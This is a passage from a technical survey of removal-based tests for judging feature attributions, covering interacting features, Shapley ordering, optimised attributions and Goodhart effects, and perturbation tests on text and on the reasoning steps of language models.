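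By this test, the attribution for CTCF was slightly worse than random. Yet integrated gradients located the known binding site more accurately for CTCF than for any other protein. The replacement therefore seems to be at fault, because a stretch of Ns raises the model's binding score. For the other four proteins, the fully masked sequence scored 0.2 or less, and removing letters by relevance clearly beat removing them at random. Han and Kim recommend checking the score of the fully masked input before computing any attribution, which takes a single run of the model.

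They also found that masking letters with Ns can change how a model splits up the sequence. DNABERT-2 reads DNA in chunks of several letters, and Ns break up these chunks. With 100 of 512 letters masked, the number of chunks rose from about 112 to 253. HyenaDNA reads one letter at a time, so its count stayed the same. A deletion curve for DNABERT-2 therefore combines the effect of losing letters with the effect of splitting the sequence differently, and comparing it with a curve for HyenaDNA is misleading.

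Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) partly address this problem in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, where they compare DNABERT-2 with a convolutional network. They remove whole chunks from DNABERT-2's input and single letters from the convolutional network's, but the same total number of letters at each step. Under MoRF, DNABERT-2's explanations generally produced larger drops when Ns or complementary letters replaced the originals. With random letters, the convolutional network's explanations produced slightly larger drops once half the sequence had been replaced. They warn that random letters can recreate meaningful patterns by accident. Testing each model with a random removal order would help to show how much of the difference comes from the attributions and how much from the models' sensitivity to damaged DNA.

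## When features interact and no single ranking is best

A removal test uses the same ranking for MoRF and LeRF, on the assumption that one order is best for both. The theorem of Iselborn and colleagues implies that this is true for additive scores, but it need not be true when features interact.

Suppose a score is 1 if feature A or feature B is present, plus 0.4 if C is present. With all three present, the score is 1.4. A and B are redundant because either one alone adds the full 1. Swapping A and B doesn't change the score, so there are only three distinct removal orders, with C removed first, second or last.

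| Removal order | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 3.2 |
| C, B, A | 1.4, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 3.4 |
| A, C, B | 1.4, 1.4, 1.0, 0 | 3.8 |

A lower curve is better in MoRF, so the best order is A, B, C. A higher curve is better in LeRF, so the best order is A, C, B, which is not the reverse of the MoRF order. Removing A first is best in both tests because it is a necessary step towards removing both A and B, and is harmless as long as B remains. Yet the first feature removed is supposed to be the most relevant in MoRF and the least relevant in LeRF.

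The ranking A, B, C has a MoRF sum of 3.2 and a LeRF sum of 3.4, so its ABPC is 0.2/4 = 0.05. No single ranking does better, although using separate rankings for the two orders would give 0.15. The Shapley values, 0.5 for A and B and 0.4 for C, produce this ranking. Occlusion gives A and B no relevance and ranks C first, which results in the lowest possible ABPC, −0.05.

*TempShap* (2026) found a similar weakness in one-at-a-time (leave-one-out) removal on time-series forecasts. Its Shapley-based method beat leave-one-out relevance in deletion tests for every combination of dataset and model. On a dataset with many redundant series, the leave-one-out curve levelled off while the Shapley-based curve kept falling.

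If a user can see only two features, A and B are the best pair to show under MoRF because removing them lowers the score by 1.0, but B and C are the best pair under LeRF because keeping them preserves the full score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that such conflicts can arise without measurement errors. Faithfulness as a general idea does not determine which comparison matters, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

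### How interactions change the area

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out how interactions enter the perturbation curves. A regression model predicts a quantity such as a house price, so neither end of the curve need be close to zero, and the baseline can be another real record. They therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. For LeRF, which they call insertion, the area with $d$ features is

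$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} s\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - \frac{d+1}{2}\big(s(x)+s(x')\big).$$

For MoRF, which they call deletion, they subtract the curve from the line, so a higher value is better in both cases. Adding the two areas cancels the line and gives $d+1$ times the ABPC.

The interaction of two features is the change from replacing both, minus the changes from replacing each alone. In the example, replacing A or B alone changes nothing and replacing both lowers the score by 1, so their interaction is −1. Hama and colleagues define an interaction $\Delta_u$ in the same spirit for every set of features $u$; for a single feature it is just the change from replacing it. They prove that the points on any removal curve add up to

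$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} s\big(x^{(k)}\big) = (d+1)\,s(x) + \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \big(d+1-\text{last}(u)\big)\,\Delta_u,$$

where $\text{last}(u)$ is the position in the removal order of the last member of $u$. An interaction affects the curve only once all its members are gone. In the order A, B, C, the interaction of A and B lowers two points by 1, and C's own effect lowers one point by 0.4. The sum is therefore 5.6 − 2 − 0.4 = 3.2, as in the table.

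Without interactions, a random order has an expected area of zero relative to the straight line. Each pairwise interaction $\Delta$ shifts the expected LeRF area by $-(d+1)\Delta/6$ and the MoRF area by the opposite amount, so only the sum of the two areas still has an expected value of zero. In the example, random orders average +0.67 for LeRF and −0.67 for MoRF. The best possible MoRF order has an area of −0.4, which looks like a failure compared with the straight line but is better than the random average.

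### When sorting by Shapley value is optimal

Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value gives the best possible curve if the score is an increasing function of an additive function, as the probability from a logistic regression is. A feature that adds more to the underlying sum raises the score at least as much as a feature that adds less, whichever other features are in place, so it also has the higher Shapley value. Swapping two adjacent features in a removal order changes only one point on the curve, and ordering them by their contributions to the sum always improves that point. Integrated gradients gives the same order if the increasing function is also differentiable.

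Hama and colleagues' counterexample has three features. Replacing them singly raises the score by 3, 2 and 1, but features 1 and 2 overlap, so their interaction is negative. If the interaction is −1.5, Shapley values split it equally between the two features and give 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Starting from a score of zero, replacing the features in this order gives 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5, which sums to 11. Replacing feature 3 before feature 2 gives 0, 3, 4, 4.5, which sums to 11.5. This sum is higher because the full interaction is subtracted from whichever overlapping feature is replaced second, so feature 2 adds only 0.5 after feature 1, while feature 3 adds 1. The Shapley order gives the lower sum for any interaction between −2 and −1. They do not regard either measure as mistaken, because the two weight interactions differently.

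Shapley values do better on the gap between two curves than on the single curve in the counterexample. If no interaction involves more than two features, the formula for the area implies that a complete run has the same ABPC as a linear model whose contributions equal the Shapley values, so sorting by Shapley value gives the highest possible ABPC. This holds because the weight of a pair's interaction in the gap is $d+1$ minus the sum of the two features' ranks, which splits evenly between them, just as the Shapley value splits the interaction. For three or more interacting features, the weight depends only on the highest and lowest rank among them, so the guarantee no longer holds. The result may help explain why Shapley values led the comparison by Blücher and colleagues, although deep networks surely also contain interactions among three or more features.

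### Six methods on houses and electrons

Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on two small neural networks. One predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of them binary. The other predicted the invariant mass of a pair of electrons from 16 measurements of collisions at CERN. For each of 391 houses and 2,000 collisions, the baseline was a similar real record with a very different prediction. The areas are in tens of millions of rupees for the houses and in gigaelectronvolts (GeV) for the collisions.

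| Method | Houses, LeRF | Houses, MoRF | Collisions, LeRF | Collisions, MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

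KernelSHAP did best overall, but integrated gradients came close with far less computation, even though it had to treat binary features as if they could take values between 0 and 1. The gradient and gradient × input had low areas partly because, unlike the top four methods, they did not use the test's baseline. When the baseline was the average collision, the area for gradient × input rose to 21.6 under LeRF, level with integrated gradients. The inputs were standardized, so the average was zero, which is the baseline that gradient × input implicitly assumes.

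The choice of baseline also affected whether the two orders agreed. KernelSHAP's LeRF and MoRF areas had a correlation of 0.82 across records when the baselines were similar collisions, but −0.28 when collisions were paired at random. With random pairs, random removal orders averaged +3.8 under LeRF and −3.8 under MoRF, which indicates strong interactions. KernelSHAP scored 30.4 under LeRF and 11.8 under MoRF on these pairs, and about 7.6 of that 18.6 difference also appears with random orders. Hama and colleagues attribute the higher LeRF areas to the predictions, which cannot fall below zero but have a long upper tail. An extreme prediction for an artificial mixture of two collisions gave one pair a LeRF area above 150 GeV, although no mass in the data exceeded 110 GeV.

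Redundancy may also make tests that use retraining less informative. When the networks were retrained after features were removed, the loss grew almost linearly, so removing the supposedly important features first did no more damage than removing the others. One proposed explanation is that other features could replace the missing ones. In the collision data, only 8 of the 16 features are independent.

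### When one ranking contains every best subset

Møller and colleagues give a condition under which a single ranking is enough. For each number $n$, let $T_n$ be the $n$ features that best preserve the model's output when the test replaces all the others. The condition is

$$T_n \subset T_{n+1} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

If the best subsets are nested in this way, ranking the features in the order they join gives the best subset of every size. This ranking makes the LeRF curve as high as possible at every point, so an attribution that maximises the area under the curve also gives all these subsets.

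The condition holds in the example with A, B and C. The best single feature to keep is B, the best pair is B and C, and the ranking B, C, A starts with both. But MoRF requires the sets of removed features to be nested, and they are not, because the most damaging single removal is C, which lowers the score to 1.0, while the most damaging pair is A and B, which leaves out C. The order A, B, C has the lowest sum only because the large drop at the second step makes up for the first step, which does not lower the score.

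If the 1 required both A and B, LeRF rather than MoRF would lack an ideal order, because the best single feature to keep would be C but the best pair would be A and B. In general, redundant features can leave MoRF without an ideal order, and features that work only in combination can do the same to LeRF.

Møller and colleagues call their condition arguably unrealistic for many real models, but they argue that anyone who explains a prediction with a single heatmap implicitly assumes it, because otherwise the map would have to change with the number of features shown. An alternative is to attribute relevance to groups of features, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does in networks that compute predictions from their own attributions. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that, for polynomial functions of correlated features, scores for single features must have some error in predicting the effect of inserting features,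 and that the lower bound on this error grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Attributions built to maximise the score

If a removal test measures the quality of an attribution, one can simply look for the ranking that scores highest. Møller and colleagues train a second network, Ra-NEM, to predict such rankings for an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. For each training image, it works as follows:

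1. Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal representations of the image and outputs a relevance for each pixel.
2. The procedure adds random noise to the relevances and keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, with $k$ drawn at random.
3. It replaces the other pixels with zeros, a blur or random noise, and runs the classifier on the result.
4. It adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the class that the classifier had predicted for the full image.

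The average of this probability over all values of $k$ is the area under the insertion curve, so the training maximises that area without computing every point. Selecting the top pixels has no useful gradient because each pixel is either selected or not, so the training uses a smooth approximation to calculate the adjustments.

Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others with four classifiers. The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Missing pixels are blurred for insertion and set to zero for deletion. NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a masking network but looks for one set of important pixels instead of a ranking.

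| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM scored highest on three classifiers but came fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Although it is trained for the test, it is not guaranteed the best result, because it predicts a ranking from what it learned on other images instead of searching for the best one for each new image. This makes it fast, at about 0.004 seconds per image compared with 12.8 for RISE.

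Ra-NEM also did well on a measure outside its training objective. On ResNet50, replacing the top 16.8% of pixels was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. But this measure also removes pixels in order of relevance, so it is closely related to the objective. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM kept its lead when Møller and colleagues used the same replacement for both curves, whether noise, zeros or a blur. The order of the other methods was less stable. RISE beat integrated gradients with each of these replacements but lost to it in the table above, where the two curves use different replacements.

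*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) instead searches for the best ranking for each input, using a score equivalent to the ABPC. Each pair of points on the two curves depends only on which features rank above a certain place, so a beam search can build the ranking from the top. It tries each feature in first place, keeps the 100 most promising starts, extends each by every remaining feature, and repeats. It usually finds a very good ranking, but not always the best one.

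Zhou and Shah tested beam search on a classifier of film reviews averaging 19 words. It reached an ABPC of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, and took slightly less time. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step still gave 0.697 and was over ten times faster than LIME. They ask why anyone who accepts the metric as a measure of quality would use a method that does not maximise it.

Optimising such a metric can be difficult. *DeepFaith* (2025), which trains a network to explain many kinds of model, needed existing attributions as examples. Training with only one of its faithfulness objectives did not converge.

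### Whether a maximised score still means anything

One answer is that a ranking with a high ABPC still identifies features whose removal changes the output early and whose presence preserves it, however someone found the ranking. The familiar objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. A search might exploit the model's odd reactions to particular incomplete inputs and find rankings that do well on only one test.

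Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. When they shuffled the rankings slightly, beam search's results fell a little faster than those of other methods but stayed the best. They also built datasets in which the words that matter are known, by giving reviews random labels and then adding or changing words according to the label. A classifier trained on these reviews can succeed only by using the added or changed words. The last two columns of the table show how many of these words each method placed at the top of its ranking. For the first of these columns, they added a sentence only to reviews of one class. For the second, they chose words such as "he" and "she" according to the label.

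| Method | ABPC | Words removed before the class changes | Added sentence found | Changed words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 92% | 60% |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 84% | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 75% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 70% | 49% |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 79% | 40% |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 77% | 50% |

Zhou and Shah conclude that their results largely dispel the concern. Beam search was no worse than established methods overall. But the tests with known answers also show that ABPC is only a loose guide to whether an attribution is correct. In six of these tests, beam search came first in one, tied for first in two and was beaten in three. The gradient had by far the lowest ABPC of the six methods, yet it found more of the added sentence than SHAP or integrated gradients did.

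Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, give the opposite answer for images. They optimised the insertion curve directly for each photograph, then examined how the classifier had produced its high scores. They switched off the internal channels that most strongly supported its prediction on the intact photograph, continuing until the probability had halved, and repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If an attribution highlights the evidence that the classifier originally used, most of its insertion score should disappear.

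The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. In the constrained version, the optimiser cannot activate neurons that were inactive on the intact photograph.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Share of insertion area that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% |
| Unconstrained optimisation | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |

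The unconstrained version had by far the highest insertion area, but most of that area did not depend on the channels behind the original prediction. Its masks had created new patterns that led the classifier to the same class. Even with a completely black input, the optimiser could make ResNet50 predict a requested class in 97.1% of cases. The constraint reduced this to 0.1%. The constrained version still had a higher insertion area than any existing method in the comparison, so not all of the gain from optimisation was spurious.

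Looking at deletion as well would have raised suspicion, because the unconstrained version had the worst deletion area. The difference between the two areas would have hidden the problem, because it is 0.642 for the unconstrained version and 0.533 for the constrained one.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every partly blank image changes the classifier's internal activity, so they can use their check to compare methods but not to show that any one of them is sound. On a vision transformer, a similar check did not separate the unconstrained version from two established methods. Their findings may differ from those of Zhou and Shah because of the inputs. An optimiser can form misleading patterns from the tens of thousands of pixels in a photograph, but it has far less freedom when searching over 19 whole words. In either case, a high score on the test used to build an attribution is not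 independent evidence for it. Independent evidence has to come from a different kind of check, such as one based on known answers or internal channels.

### What the order leaves out

Rankings also discard the magnitudes of the attributions. In the credit example, the attributions $(4, 2, 1, -3)$ and $(100, 2, 1.9, -0.1)$ put the features in the same order, so they have the same perturbation curves. The first gives the exact contributions, while the second makes the top feature look fifty times as important as the next. Beam search provides only an order, and Møller and colleagues say that the values from Ra-NEM also convey only an order. Infidelity and Sensitivity-N test magnitudes, but they are unguided.

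Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, add magnitudes to the guided test. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) compares two curves. Let $m_k$ be the score after inserting the top $k$ features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted so that it never falls. Let $q_k$ be the share of the total absolute relevance that these features hold. The insertion version is the average of

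$$m_k - |m_k - q_k|$$

over all steps. The second term is a penalty for any mismatch between the two curves. The deletion version compares the falling score with $1-q_k$ and adds the penalty, because a lower deletion result is better.

For a photograph of a warplane, a version of integrated gradients had an insertion area of 0.992 and guided backpropagation had 0.975. The integrated gradients heatmap was noisy and spread much of its relevance over pixels that hardly affected the score, so its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting the penalties reversed their order, to 0.809 and 0.908. In larger experiments, adding a constant to every relevance changed the MAS results substantially but did not change those of the older tests. MAS also ranked methods more consistently from image to image. With ResNet101 on ImageNet, it raised Krippendorff's alpha for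 the insertion test from 0.479 to 0.634.

The penalty is based on the assumption that relevance should build up in proportion to the score, which again works best for additive models. In the example with A, B and C, an attribution of 1, 0 and 0.4 has no penalty in the insertion version, because C completes the score once A is in place and B adds nothing. The Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 are equal for A and B, which play identical roles in the model, but they are penalised because A alone produces 71% of the score with only 36% of the relevance. The deletion version gives the Shapley values the better score, so using magnitudes brings back the conflict between the two orders. MAS also uses absolute relevances, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

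Greater consistency doesn't prove validity either. In the ResNet101 experiments by Walker and colleagues, MAS consistently ranked guided backpropagation above the version of integrated gradients tested, and both above the plain gradient. But guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Guided backpropagation produces sharp, clean heatmaps, which score better under the penalty.

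## Removal tests on language models

Removal tests also work on text, where the features can be words, sentences or whole reasoning steps. The experimenter has to decide what to replace the removed text with. If the model writes text instead of choosing a class, the experimenter also has to decide how to turn its answer into a score.

### Taking words out of a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An experimenter can remove a token in several ways:

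- delete it, which shortens the text
- replace it with a placeholder, such as a special mask token
- set its embedding to zero
- leave the text unchanged but change the attention mask, a setting that controls which tokens the model can draw on
- let another language model fill the gap.

Deletion is the simplest way to remove a word, but its effect varies from word to word. Deleting "plot" from "the plot is not dull" breaks the grammar, while deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deletion also shifts every later token to a new position and can change how the text is split into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the attention mask to avoid both problems. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) replaces tokens instead, partly to keep the text length stable.

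### Scoring a generated answer

If the model writes an answer, the usual score is the average log-probability of the answer it originally gave. For an input $x$ and an original answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The experimenter removes part of the input and computes how probable the same answer is now. This takes one run of the model, without generating new text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and takes the exponential of that average, which gives a typical probability per token.

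The formula uses the model's probability for each word of the original answer given the earlier words, and those earlier words can make up for missing evidence. Suppose the answer is "New York", and removing a sentence from the source lowers the probability of "New" from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the probability of "York" after "New" at 0.9. The log-probability of "New" falls by 2.3, but the average over the two words falls by only 1.15.

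Some commercial models return only text, so the experimenter has to generate a new answer for each altered input and measure its similarity to the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this approach is limited on Wikipedia biographies, because models can still write plausible text from memory when the supporting sentences are removed. The answer may therefore change little even when the attribution chose the right sentence.

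### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many tests on text use two measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed for comparing explanations of text classifiers. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Agreement with these passages measures plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues added two measures of faithfulness. Let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation selects, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $s$ the probability of the predicted class. Then

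$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r).$$

Good attributions have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction weakens without the selected tokens, and low sufficiency, meaning that those tokens alone support the prediction almost as well as the whole text.

Each measure corresponds to one point on a perturbation curve. If $r$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ tokens, comprehensiveness is the drop after $k$ MoRF removals, and sufficiency is the drop after $d-k$ LeRF removals. In the credit example, removing the top feature, A, lowers the score from 4 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 4. Keeping only A leaves the score at 4, so sufficiency is 0. Like the two removal orders, the two measures provide separate information only if the features interact.

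The choice of $k$ is arbitrary, so experimenters usually average over several values. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that ERASER calls these averages AOPC, although in most image papers AOPC refers only to MoRF. The selected share is commonly 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, so sufficiency is measured on inputs with as little as 5% of the text left.

DeYoung and colleagues called these measures a starting point and said how best to measure faithfulness was an open question. As with other removal tests, people can optimise for the measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of LIME explanations on one ERASER dataset from 0.16 to 0.66 without changing the classifier's accuracy. The measures remain in use, sometimes under other names. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a "disruption" test, which sets the embeddings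 of the top $K$ tokens to zero, and a "recovery" test, which does the same to all the other tokens.

Both measures treat all the selected tokens alike. "Soft" versions instead blank out a random part of each token's embedding, in proportion to its relevance. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used them to compare their attribution method, which adds a small amount of noise to one token at a time, with nine others on six language models. Noiser had the highest average score on all three datasets. On a set of factual sentences it scored 1.81, against 0.59 for the next best method, on a scale where random relevances score 0.

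However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in the soft versions, a method with larger relevances on average can keep more of the input. Noiser's lead may therefore partly reflect the size of its relevances. To correct for this, the paper rescales each method's relevances so that all methods keep the same expected amount of information.

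### Training a model on incomplete texts

Hooker and colleagues had argued that one cannot tell whether a score falls because of lost information or because of distribution shift. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) replied that, for one particular trained model, the cause is clearly the replacement of the features. They argued instead that unnatural inputs are a problem because the model never learned from data how to respond to them.

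For example, a classifier may be trained to label single words as positive or negative without ever seeing a mask token. If a test masks the word, the classifier's only input is a mask token, and its response depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Any explanation or test that uses this response depends on the same accidents, but people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned.

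Their remedy is to train the model on each text and also on a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. Unlike remove and retrain, this method lets experimenters test explanations of individual predictions by the model that people will use, but it does not help explain a model that already exists.

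Hase and colleagues also compared ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the mask token. Setting embeddings to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token did. Averaging over words suggested by another language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because plausible new words can be evidence for a different class. With the special training, the methods they tested differed very little.

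They then searched for the sets of tokens with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the model. Random search tries random sets and keeps the best. Their own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets, makes small changes to each and keeps only the changes that improve the result. It was the only method that consistently beat random search across the six datasets. The table shows results in percentage points for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

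| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, special training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |

A method that loses to random search may still beat a random ranking. Random search tests hundreds of sets and uses the results to choose one, and it can choose a different set for each share of tokens and each measure. LIME and integrated gradients have to use a single ranking throughout.

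Every method in the table had lower comprehensiveness after the special training. Hase and colleagues explain that removals that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find with an ordinary model, because it has not learned to handle incomplete texts. Much of the 72.8 may therefore reflect this weakness in the model.

### Replacing words with other words

Mask tokens suit BERT because its original training consists of filling them in. Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict the next token, and they may never have seen a mask. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, therefore replace important words with other words that keep the text natural. Their test follows the MoRF order:

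1. Fine-tune a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label.
2. Use an attribution to rank the tokens that led the tested model to choose its label over the second most likely one.
3. Mask the top 10% of the tokens and have the editor fill the gaps to fit the second label.
4. If the tested model does not switch to that label, mask 20%, and so on up to 50%.

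The result is the average share of tokens masked, and a lower share is better.

The tests used two versions of the Gemma-2b model, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained only to follow instructions in general. An altered text counted as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. The table shows the share of unnatural texts for the instruction-following version, on sentences from film reviews. The columns are the attributions used to choose the words.

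| Replacement | Gradient size | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Editor (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Attention mask | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |

The two replacements that worked best for BERT are therefore poor choices here. For the fine-tuned version, no replacement produced more than 2.3% unnatural texts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models are robust. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model lose information about general properties of language, so this version may instead be worse at detecting unnatural text.

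With the instruction-following version, only the editors gave rankings of attribution methods that agreed well with each other. With the fine-tuned version, all the replacements gave similar rankings.

Differences between attribution methods were modest. With the smallest editor and the film-review sentences, the fine-tuned model switched labels or reached the limit after an average of 33.5% of tokens for gradient size, 35.5% for occlusion, 44.1% for KernelSHAP and 45.7% for integrated gradients. The average for a random order was 44.6%. For the instruction-following version, the averages were between 40.8% and 44.7% for the same four methods and 44.8% for a random order. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random order for that version.

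The editor adds evidence for another label, so this test measures something different from removal. In "the film is a delight", changing "a" to "no" reverses the meaning, although "a" was hardly evidence that the review was positive. An attribution can score well by highlighting places where a new word would have a large effect. This may help gradient size, which measures sensitivity to change, and hurt integrated gradients, which used a baseline of zero embeddings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model.

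### Summaries and answers to questions

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a MoRF test to evaluate MExGen, a method for finding which parts of a document led to a summary or an answer. MExGen first attributes the output to whole sentences. It then splits the most relevant sentences into phrases or words and repeats the attribution, which saves many model runs on long documents. It can use occlusion, C-LIME or L-SHAP. The last two are variants of LIME and Shapley values that remove only a few units at a time.

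The test deletes the units with the highest relevance per token first, until at least 20% of the tokens are gone. The result is the area under the curve of the score drop, so a higher value is better. There is no least-relevant-first (LeRF) test. The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for spans of text and had at least as many model runs as the method being tested. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

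| Dataset and model | MExGen, C-LIME | MExGen, occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
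| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP by 7% to 46% in seven cases and lost by 3% in the eighth. Plain occlusion came close to C-LIME in every case, so most of C-LIME's lead does not depend on its more elaborate algorithm.

With Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, the MExGen curves led only until between 8% and 13% of the tokens had been removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP catches up because it removes larger groups when it computes its relevances. Ancona and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared occlusion with integrated gradients. A test that continued past the 20% limit could therefore favour PartitionSHAP more.

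The score also affects the result. DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large provided log-probabilities. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B, the experimenters had only the generated text, so they used a separate summarisation model to score how well the new output predicted the original. An attribution generally did best when it used the same score as the test. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought attributions based on the similarity of the generated texts explained a summary better, and 35% preferred those based on log-probabilities. But on the perturbation curves, log-probability attributions did well whichever score the test used. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, which is closer to plausibility.

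Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked language models to rank the parts of a document by their importance for the summary the models had written. With log-probabilities as the score, the rankings by Granite-3.3-8B reached areas of 9.5 on XSUM and 7.1 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 18.9 and 17.3 for C-LIME. With a score based on text alone, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer, at 10.5 against 12.7 on XSUM and 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. MExGen has an advantage in this comparison because it measures how removals affect the same score that the test uses.

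Using BERT to fill the gaps left by removed words gave no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. This is consistent with Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's findings, because their editor is designed to push the text towards another label.

### Steps in a written chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that attributes each step, and each part of the final answer, to the text before it. AttriCoT splits the prompt and the output into units and removes one unit at a time. After each removal, it runs the model on the remaining text and records how each later unit's average log-probability changes. It then fits a linear model to these changes.

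The default version of AttriCoT fits a linear model with as many coefficients as distinct measurements, so the fit is exact. Each coefficient equals the drop from removing one unit, which makes this version equivalent to occlusion. Another version uses twice as many runs and also removes random pairs of units.

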